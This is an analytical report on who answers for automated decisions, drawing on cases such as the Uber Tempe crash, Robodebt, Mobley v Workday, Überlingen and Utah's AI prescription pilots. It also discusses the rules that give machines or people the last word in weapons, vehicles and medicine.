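Many people see an example in the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the last seconds from the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its programmers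 hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings, so for the next 4.1 seconds it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before the impact and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before it, in which time a car at 40 miles an hour covers less than four metres.

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, started looking down six seconds before the impact, allegedly at her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

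Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. She had to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without her help. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family within two weeks, but no criminal court ever examined the company's part in her death. Chiodo and colleagues overlook the settlement when they say the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way.

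Developers may expect from the start that the operator will take the blame. One of the paper's authors advised more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, and several times heard developers dismiss a possible failure as "human error" that wasn't their responsibility. Nobody is checking for mistakes if the developers leave that to the operator and the operator relies on the machine to be right.

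### Three ways to involve a person

Chiodo and colleagues wanted a definition of human involvement that a company couldn't meet just by putting someone in front of a screen. They took it from the theory of computation, where an "oracle machine" can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their definition the outside source is a person, and a question is "real" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results. Being able to stop the machine doesn't count as involvement under this definition.

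The number of real questions separates three arrangements. The paper illustrates them with a route planner, and a bank's lending software could work in the same ways:

| Arrangement | Real questions | Route planner | Lending software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Offers one route, which the driver takes or rejects | Writes a refusal, which the officer can only send or stop |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Offers several routes, and the driver picks one | Offers several loan terms or a refusal, and the officer picks one |
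| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit set in advance | Asks about the trip, uses each answer to choose the next question, and may finally suggest the train | Asks about a gap in employment, then asks for other facts depending on the answer |

Uber's test car was an example of trivial monitoring, since Vasquez could brake or take the wheel but couldn't influence how the software drove.

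In mathematical terms, endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the machine turns its whole problem into one question and returns the person's answer unchanged. Involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the machine can work with the answers and ask more questions. With the same person, a machine can solve more kinds of problem through involved interaction. But asking many questions isn't enough to make an interaction involved. A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions is nearly equivalent to one choice from a menu of 1,048,576 options, although no person could read a menu that long.

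It is hard to tell which arrangement a bank really has. Its software could ask the officer ten questions and ignore the answers, so an auditor would have to examine the program as well as watch the officer. The officer's behaviour matters too. Chiodo and colleagues classify the use of SCHUFA's credit scores as a weak form of endpoint action, though the court treated it as trivial monitoring. The banks could have departed from the score but hardly ever did. The classification describes the power an arrangement gives a person, which is closer to formal authority than to real authority.

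Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about how the machine is reaching its result. But they also find what they call an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. Under trivial monitoring, nobody can see how the software reached its refusal, but the officer's part is clear because he either sent the letter or stopped it. After twenty exchanges, the bank has a record of every question and answer, but it may not be able to tell whether the mistake came from the officer's fourth answer or from how the software used it.

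The paper supports this trade-off with informal argument, not a mathematical proof, and "unavoidable" seems too strong. A bank could change the officer's fourth answer, run the software again and see whether the result changes. This test would work less well if the new answer led to questions that the officer never saw. The trade-off also matters less to an applicant than to the bank, because the applicant doesn't need to know whether the officer or the software made the mistake if the bank is responsible for both.

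Who answers for a decision also matters when a bank's officer uses software that belongs to another company. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that judges could learn from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Under that rule, a worker whose employers accounted for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of his exposure would have lost half his compensation if the first had gone bankrupt. Within three months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a worker could claim the full amount from any one of the liable employers. Parliament's rule would also suit people harmed by AI systems, especially as there is no measure like years of exposure for dividing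 responsibility for a wrong decision between a bank and its vendor.

### What courts and legislators have decided

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on its website, the airline didn't accept such claims after travel, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal's small-claims decisions don't bind other courts,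 and the chatbot gave information instead of making a decision, but the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a company that let software decide.

*Mobley v Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, tests whether the software vendor must answer for the decision too. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He says the software discriminated against him. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court didn't consider Workday an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Workday could be the employers' "agent", since it was plausible that they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias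 Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the court conditionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together.

Judge Rita Lin refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the case on 22 June 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Most importantly for vendors, she rejected Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable under California's discrimination law if the employer using its software wasn't. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, reports that she did so because an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination. She also let applicants from outside California rely on the law, since they allege that Workday ran the screening from its headquarters there.

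The applicants haven't yet proved that the software discriminated or even that it made the decisions. Workday told ITPro in *'The claims in the suit are false'* that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. If the applicants can show that employers routinely followed the software's rankings, that defence will look much like SCHUFA's. Even if Workday is liable, the employers may be liable too.

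In the European Union, it will soon be easier to claim compensation from the makers of defective software. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but too technically complex for the injured person to prove. Under the preamble, a maker that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which contradicts Matthias's conclusion with respect to compensation.

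The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover cases where the only harm is discrimination or financial loss. A patient injured by diagnostic software could therefore claim under it, but a woman whose bank wrongly refuses her a loan couldn't.

The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped her. The European Commission's 2022 draft would still have required people to prove that a company was at fault, but it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The woman can still claim compensation under the GDPR if the bank broke its rules, for instance by automating her refusal when no exception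 allowed it. If the bank followed the rules and the machine made a mistake, she depends on national law, which will usually require her to prove fault.

### Robodebt

Welfare recipients cannot switch to another welfare office the way dissatisfied customers can sometimes switch banks. Governments can also take money back without going to court first. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took money from hundreds of thousands of people this way because of a faulty calculation.

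Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people reported with the totals their employers gave the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. Wherever this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software calculated a debt.

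Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no income during those 13 fortnights. The software divides her A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If each dollar above A$100 cuts the benefit by 50 cents, the software calculates a debt of A$450 for each fortnight on benefit, or A$5,850 in total. A 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

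Before Robodebt, a mismatch only led to an investigation. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview, describes how the department removed this check to save money. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week. The letters left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people had to respond online. People had to disprove debts going back about five years, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

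Many people never answered, often because the letter had gone to an old address. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have expected the software to use averages for most of the others. By late January 2017, the software had calculated debts from averages for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so nobody could check it.

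Robodebt had no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because its software didn't learn and its mistakes were predictable. It divided annual income by 26 to estimate what a person earned each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely said that how the department assessed income wouldn't change. Officials later misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, and ministers then used his favourable report to defend the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averages couldn't prove them, but the department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. In 2018, outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the government never had it finalised. The government conceded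 only in November 2019, after two people had gone to the Federal Court.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it also paid about A$112 million in 2022 under a first settlement, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for this money, which averages A$3,800 each. It puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

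Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four of corruption. The Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer either official to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to it weren't admissible in a criminal trial. Taxpayers paid for the harm, and so far no official has faced criminal punishment as a result of the referrals.

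### A letter without a decision

In another Australian case, the government argued that a letter from its own computer didn't express a decision. The tax office wrote to a man named Pintarich in 2014, agreeing to accept about A$839,000 to settle his tax debt, including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest. It explained that an official had entered information into a program that produced standard letters, and hadn't read the letter before it went out.

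In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the idea of a decision had to change now that machines made so many decisions. He also thought it unfair for an agency to disown a letter that looked like a decision to the person who received it.

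The majority's reasoning could be dangerous if courts applied it to every automated decision. An agency could go back on a computer's favourable answer because no official had thought about it. Someone who received an unfavourable answer might be unable to appeal, since rights of appeal often require a "decision". But the case concerned a badly supervised letter, not a program that the tax office had authorised to settle debts. Legislators can also prevent these problems. Australia's social security law lets officials arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as made by the head of the department.

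That provision was already in force during Robodebt. Such a rule gives people a decision to appeal against, but it doesn't require anyone to check it first. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the underlying rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also suggested that the government consider a body to monitor and audit such systems.

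### What answering for a decision requires

Whoever answers for a decision needs the power to change it. Artzt and deVadoss consider oversight meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. The officer with 300 refusals a day doesn't have the time. His manager can give him fewer files, change the cut-off or switch the software off, so the manager should answer for errors that the officer had no real chance to catch.

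The person responsible for a decision also needs to know how the system performs, and choosing not to find out shouldn't excuse them. Australia's government left the solicitors' opinion in draft, but it could still have read the draft. When a company buys software, the vendor may keep the evidence to itself. Law360 reports that a judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. An employer can't count on seeing a vendor's tests after something has gone wrong, so it should get the right to audit the software written into its contract, or test the results itself.

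Records of a machine's decisions need to last as long as disputes over them. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but Mobley's case is in its fourth year. A bank that deleted its logs after six months might be unable to show why it refused an applicant who sued a year later. The logs also need to record what the reviewer saw and changed, or the bank won't be able to tell the reviewer's mistakes from the machine's.

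Finally, someone has to be able to pay. In the earlier example, a machine had a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would cost €10 million. A small vendor without insurance would go bankrupt, and no loan officer could pay that much. Even when a government has enough money, compensation can be slow. Services Australia says that Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the new Robodebt settlement, expects to start making individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averaging.

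A bank is usually better placed to meet these requirements than its officer or the applicant. It chose the software, can change how its staff use it, keeps the files and can buy insurance. The applicant should therefore be able to claim the full amount from the bank, and the bank can then try to recover the vendor's share.

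## Why do weapons, vehicles and medicine give the last word to different parties?

A bank has days to consider a loan, can reverse most wrong refusals, can test its software on past applications and can pay for its mistakes. Other fields lack some of these advantages. An airline crew may have half a minute to avoid another aircraft, and nobody can take back a missile strike. A pilot must obey a collision warning even if a human controller says otherwise, while a California insurer may not let software deny a treatment as unnecessary. Four factors might explain why the rules differ: how much time there is to decide, whether an error can be reversed, how well the machine can be tested, and who is liable.

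### Two standards for weapons

The United States doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government said in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander may exercise it before any target has appeared.

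Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles over a valley for an hour and attacks any tank it recognises. She has chosen the valley, the hour and the kind of target, but the software chooses which tank to attack. The directive permits this if the weapon passes its reviews. The military must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

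The limit on area matters because the share of a weapon's strikes that are mistakes depends on the mix of military and civilian objects there. Suppose the drone recognises 99 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian ones for military. If 9,000 of 10,000 vehicles in an area are military, it attacks 8,910 of them and 20 civilian ones. If only 100 are military, it attacks 99 of them and 198 civilian ones, so two-thirds of its strikes are mistakes, even though the software is equally good in both places. A test on an open battlefield is therefore a poor guide to how the drone would perform near a town.

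Many governments and campaigners prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it has no universally accepted definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in 2018. They derived its two conditions from a theory that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons.

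Under the "tracking" condition, a system has to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a school bus stops beside a tank that a drone is targeting, the drone's commander has a reason not to fire. A drone that can't recognise the bus, or fires anyway, fails the condition. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for it. The drone fails this condition if the commander didn't know that it confuses tractors with tanks, and the engineer knew but had no idea that anyone would use it over farmland.

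Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. An operator who confirms targets he can't assess may fail both, while a drone that reliably holds its fire near civilians could pass if its commander understands it well. The two standards are therefore more alike than they sound. They differ mainly after launch, because tracking requires the weapon to keep acting on the commander's reasons when circumstances change. According to Liu and Xu, the United States criticises meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous, although its own term, "appropriate", is hardly more precise.

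On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a simpler rule for nuclear weapons, that humans must keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement isn't a treaty, provides for no inspections, and doesn't cover the software that warns leaders of an attack, where machines may have the most influence. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. He had no power to launch anything, but his superiors depended on his report. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a machine's warning might have little real control over the decision to launch, despite having formal authority over it.

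### The case for a ban, and the case against

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2021 Russia, the United States and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

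The review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 went a little further, giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to launch negotiations on a rulebook. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them.

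Supporters of a ban argue from the existing laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that these duties are hard to fulfil because the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Proportionality is especially difficult to automate because a target's military value can change during a battle, and experts may disagree about how many civilian deaths that value could justify. The UN human rights office also warned that, without a prohibition, weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain.

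Opponents reply that those laws already apply to every weapon. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the American delegation in 2021 preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would help clarify what international law requires. A total ban would also remove some defences. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 700 metres a second arrives in about 36 seconds, and a crew facing several at once can't approve each interception. If machines someday make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, banning them could lead to more civilian deaths.

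Compliance with a ban is also hard to check. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which the owner can change after an inspection. Diplomats also warned in 2021 that a treaty would achieve little if the countries that make these weapons stayed out of it.

The objection about missile defence is a good reason to reject a total ban, but not the rule the Red Cross wants, which would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under that rule, a ship could still shoot down missiles. Inspection would remain difficult, so such a treaty would have to rely partly on stigma. Campaigners point to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated outside the convention. But a ban of this kind may be weakest when a government believes it needs the weapon. Finland,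 Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

### Why pilots obey the machine

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate by radio, then instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev with 69 people on board, most of them children, and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended, and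 all 71 people died.

The planes would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other without it, because the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. They collided because each crew followed a different authority. German investigators found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whom to obey.

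International rules now require pilots to follow an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, at once, even if a controller orders otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS is the better choice because it updates the other aircraft's position about once a second and coordinates both manoeuvres. A controller works from a slower radar picture and may not know what instructions the crews have received. Engineers can also simulate millions of encounters, since the danger depends mostly on positions and speeds and neither crew is trying to deceive the other.

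Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no level for this arrangement, in which the machine decides and a person has to comply. The captain keeps formal command of the aircraft, but for half a minute TCAS decides whether it climbs or descends.

It also took a disaster to change the rules. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and ignored a TCAS instruction to climb. The risk of conflicting instructions was therefore known 17 months before the Überlingen collision. A man who lost his wife and two children in that collision later killed the controller who had handled the flights. A Swiss court later convicted four managers at the controller's employer, which had tolerated leaving one person in charge at night.

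### Britain's new driver

A trained pilot can carry out a TCAS instruction within seconds, but a person who has been reading for half an hour in a self-driving car can't be expected to brake that quickly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Uber test car in Tempe would not have qualified, because it depended on its driver to watch the road.

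Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for offences, such as speeding or dangerous driving, that arise from how the car drives itself. He is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and he must remain fit to drive. The car may signal him to take over, but it must give him enough time to do so. Once that time has passed, his immunity ends, even if he hasn't taken over. For vehicles that need no such person, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

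Suppose a car drives itself at 40 miles an hour through a 30 zone and injures a cyclist. The user-in-charge gets no speeding penalty. The regulator can fine the company, restrict what the car may do or withdraw its authorisation. Under a 2018 law, the cyclist claims from the car's insurer, which can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. She doesn't have to find out whether a sensor, a line of code or the person in the seat was at fault.

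Under the Act, self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. British roads have roughly one death for every 200 million vehicle miles. By the rule of thumb used earlier for rare errors, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below even the average. Regulators can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are far more common. The government has said it will implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

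### From eye tests to prescriptions

American regulators first let a machine decide a narrow medical question. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year. In a trial with 900 patients, it identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and cleared 89.5 per cent of the others. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would miss about 25 of them and send 84 of the others to a specialist unnecessarily. The specialist would correct the false alarms, and the next year's test might find many of the missed cases.

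Utah has gone further by letting software authorise treatment. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved US programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

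State and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also protects clinicians from discipline if they take part "solely by being the named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient. A renewal can therefore carry the name of a clinician whose authority over it was only formal.

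Doctors' control over Doctronic's AI prescription system in Utah is supposed to shrink in stages. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system handles that class by itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request.

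The results from the first five months come to this for every 1,000 requests:

| The system's answer | Requests | What the physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first physician agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on about 65 |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | They considered about 193 referrals appropriate and about 87 overly cautious |

The first physician agreed with 91 per cent of the 720 renewals, and a second physician reviewed only those the first had questioned. At least one of them approved 97 per cent of the 720, leaving about 22 that neither approved. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the 655 undisputed renewals, some of which a second physician might have questioned. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information its system had gathered, so they could easily have missed what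 it failed to ask. The agreement rate doesn't measure how patients fared.

After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found vulnerabilities that someone could exploit deliberately, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician was still authorising every renewal, so the safety record covers the system and the physicians together.

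The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that a physician reviewed every refill. The American College of Physicians objected to what comes later, arguing that no AI system should approve a refill without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to discover a worsening condition or a side effect. The objection is strongest for patients who see their doctor regularly, but someone in a rural county without a doctor may have to choose between the software and running out of pills.

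Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and its contract preserves patients' right to sue the company. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. An insurer pays only after someone has established liability, and a patient may find it hard to show what a careful program should have asked her.

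In October 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, issue first-time prescriptions. Its app examines photographs of a patient's face and chooses among eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). To advance, the app must agree with the physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases and miss no patient who shouldn't get the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Such patients may be rare, so a poor app could pass the second test by chance. If there are only five among the first 100, an app that misses 45 per cent of them would still have a one in twenty chance of catching all five.

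### Where doctors must decide

Illinois took the opposite course in August 2025. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes the state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act as one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with safeguards, for keeping notes.

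A machine's therapy is harder to test than its reading of an eye photograph. A patient may improve for reasons unrelated to what the therapist said, and a bad answer to a suicidal person can do irreversible harm. These are reasons to demand strong evidence before a machine treats anyone, as Utah claims to do, but Illinois gives developers no way to earn more authority by providing that evidence.

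Under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. Insurers can still let software approve treatment, so the law requires a person only for decisions that go against the patient.

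In Utah too, the software can approve a prescription but passes doubtful cases to a physician. A wrong approval there, however, can be the dangerous error, because the patient may take a drug that no longer suits her. Utah therefore depends much more on the software detecting doubtful cases, which is the weak point of any deferral system.

California's rule doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Licensed doctors had already signed those denials, so requiring a doctor's signature wouldn't by itself have changed them.

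### What explains the differences

| Decision | Time to act | Reversible? | Can the machine be tested well? | Who answers for errors? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Minutes | No | No | Political leaders, if anyone | A person |
| Military strike | Seconds to days | No | Poorly | States and commanders | A person or a machine |
| Avoiding a mid-air collision | Half a minute | No | Yes | Airlines and air traffic services | The machine |
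| Driving in Britain from 2027 | Seconds | Often not | Increasingly | The authorised company | The machine, when driving itself |
| Screening for eye disease | Weeks | Mostly | Yes | Mainly the developer and the clinic | The machine, on referral |
| Renewing a prescription in Utah | Days | Usually | Partly | Unclear | A physician for now |
| Denying treatment in California | Hours to days | Sometimes | Partly | The insurer | A clinician |

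Whether a mistake can be undone doesn't fully explain who gets the last word. A mid-air collision is as final as a missile strike, yet pilots have to obey their collision-avoidance system. The time available explains that rule, as well as automatic missile defence and self-driving cars, because a person who can't respond soon enough can't usefully have the final say. But it doesn't explain why Utah is automating prescription renewals, since those could wait a day for a doctor.

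The best explanation for these cases is how well people can test the machine. Collision avoidance and eye screening have clear right answers and plenty of examples, and machines have authority over both. Nuclear launch has neither, and governments reserve that decision for people. The main exception is the military strike, where American policy allows a machine to choose the target even though the enemy will try to make the test results useless. An exception this large suggests that testing better explains which decisions machines should have authority over than which ones they actually do.

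Liability usually follows from a decision to give a machine authority rather than causing that decision. British legislators wanted self-driving cars, and moved responsibility to companies so that people could use them fairly. Liability can still make a company hesitate to release a bad system, since it would have to pay for crashes or injuries. This deterrent is weak in war, because the victims of a mistaken strike can rarely sue the army or the manufacturer. Rules agreed in advance therefore matter more for weapons than for cars, although governments have found them harder to agree on.

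Politics explains that failure better than any of the four factors. Countries that make autonomous weapons don't want to give them up, and the consensus rule lets any one of them block an agreement. The nuclear statement was easier because neither Washington nor Beijing had announced any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Politics also explains why Utah and Illinois, which had access to the same technology, treated it differently. Utah had a programme for suspending rules that stood in a company's way and, according to Doctronic's proposal, a shortage of primary care doctors in all but five of its counties. Illinois legislators wanted to protect patients from unqualified therapists, and they included software in that category.

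## How much authority do AI agents hold in practice, and who grants it?

Software that refuses a loan or renews a prescription makes one kind of decision, and the people responsible can set rules for it. An AI agent receives a goal and takes whatever actions are needed to reach it. Suppose a bank tells an agent to collect its overdue loans. Within a few hours, the agent may read 300 files, write to borrowers, agree new payment dates and pass some accounts to a debt collector. The bank authorizes all of this once, before anyone knows what most of the actions will be.

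The bank also has to decide how closely to supervise the agent's work. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, which is the set of decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that may reschedule any loan has wide authority, but it has little autonomy if an employee checks each new date. Capability is separate from both. In a simulated beer supply chain, Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak link between the agents' autonomy and costs. More autonomy helped the firms nearer the brewery and harmed those nearer the customer.

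### From operator to observer

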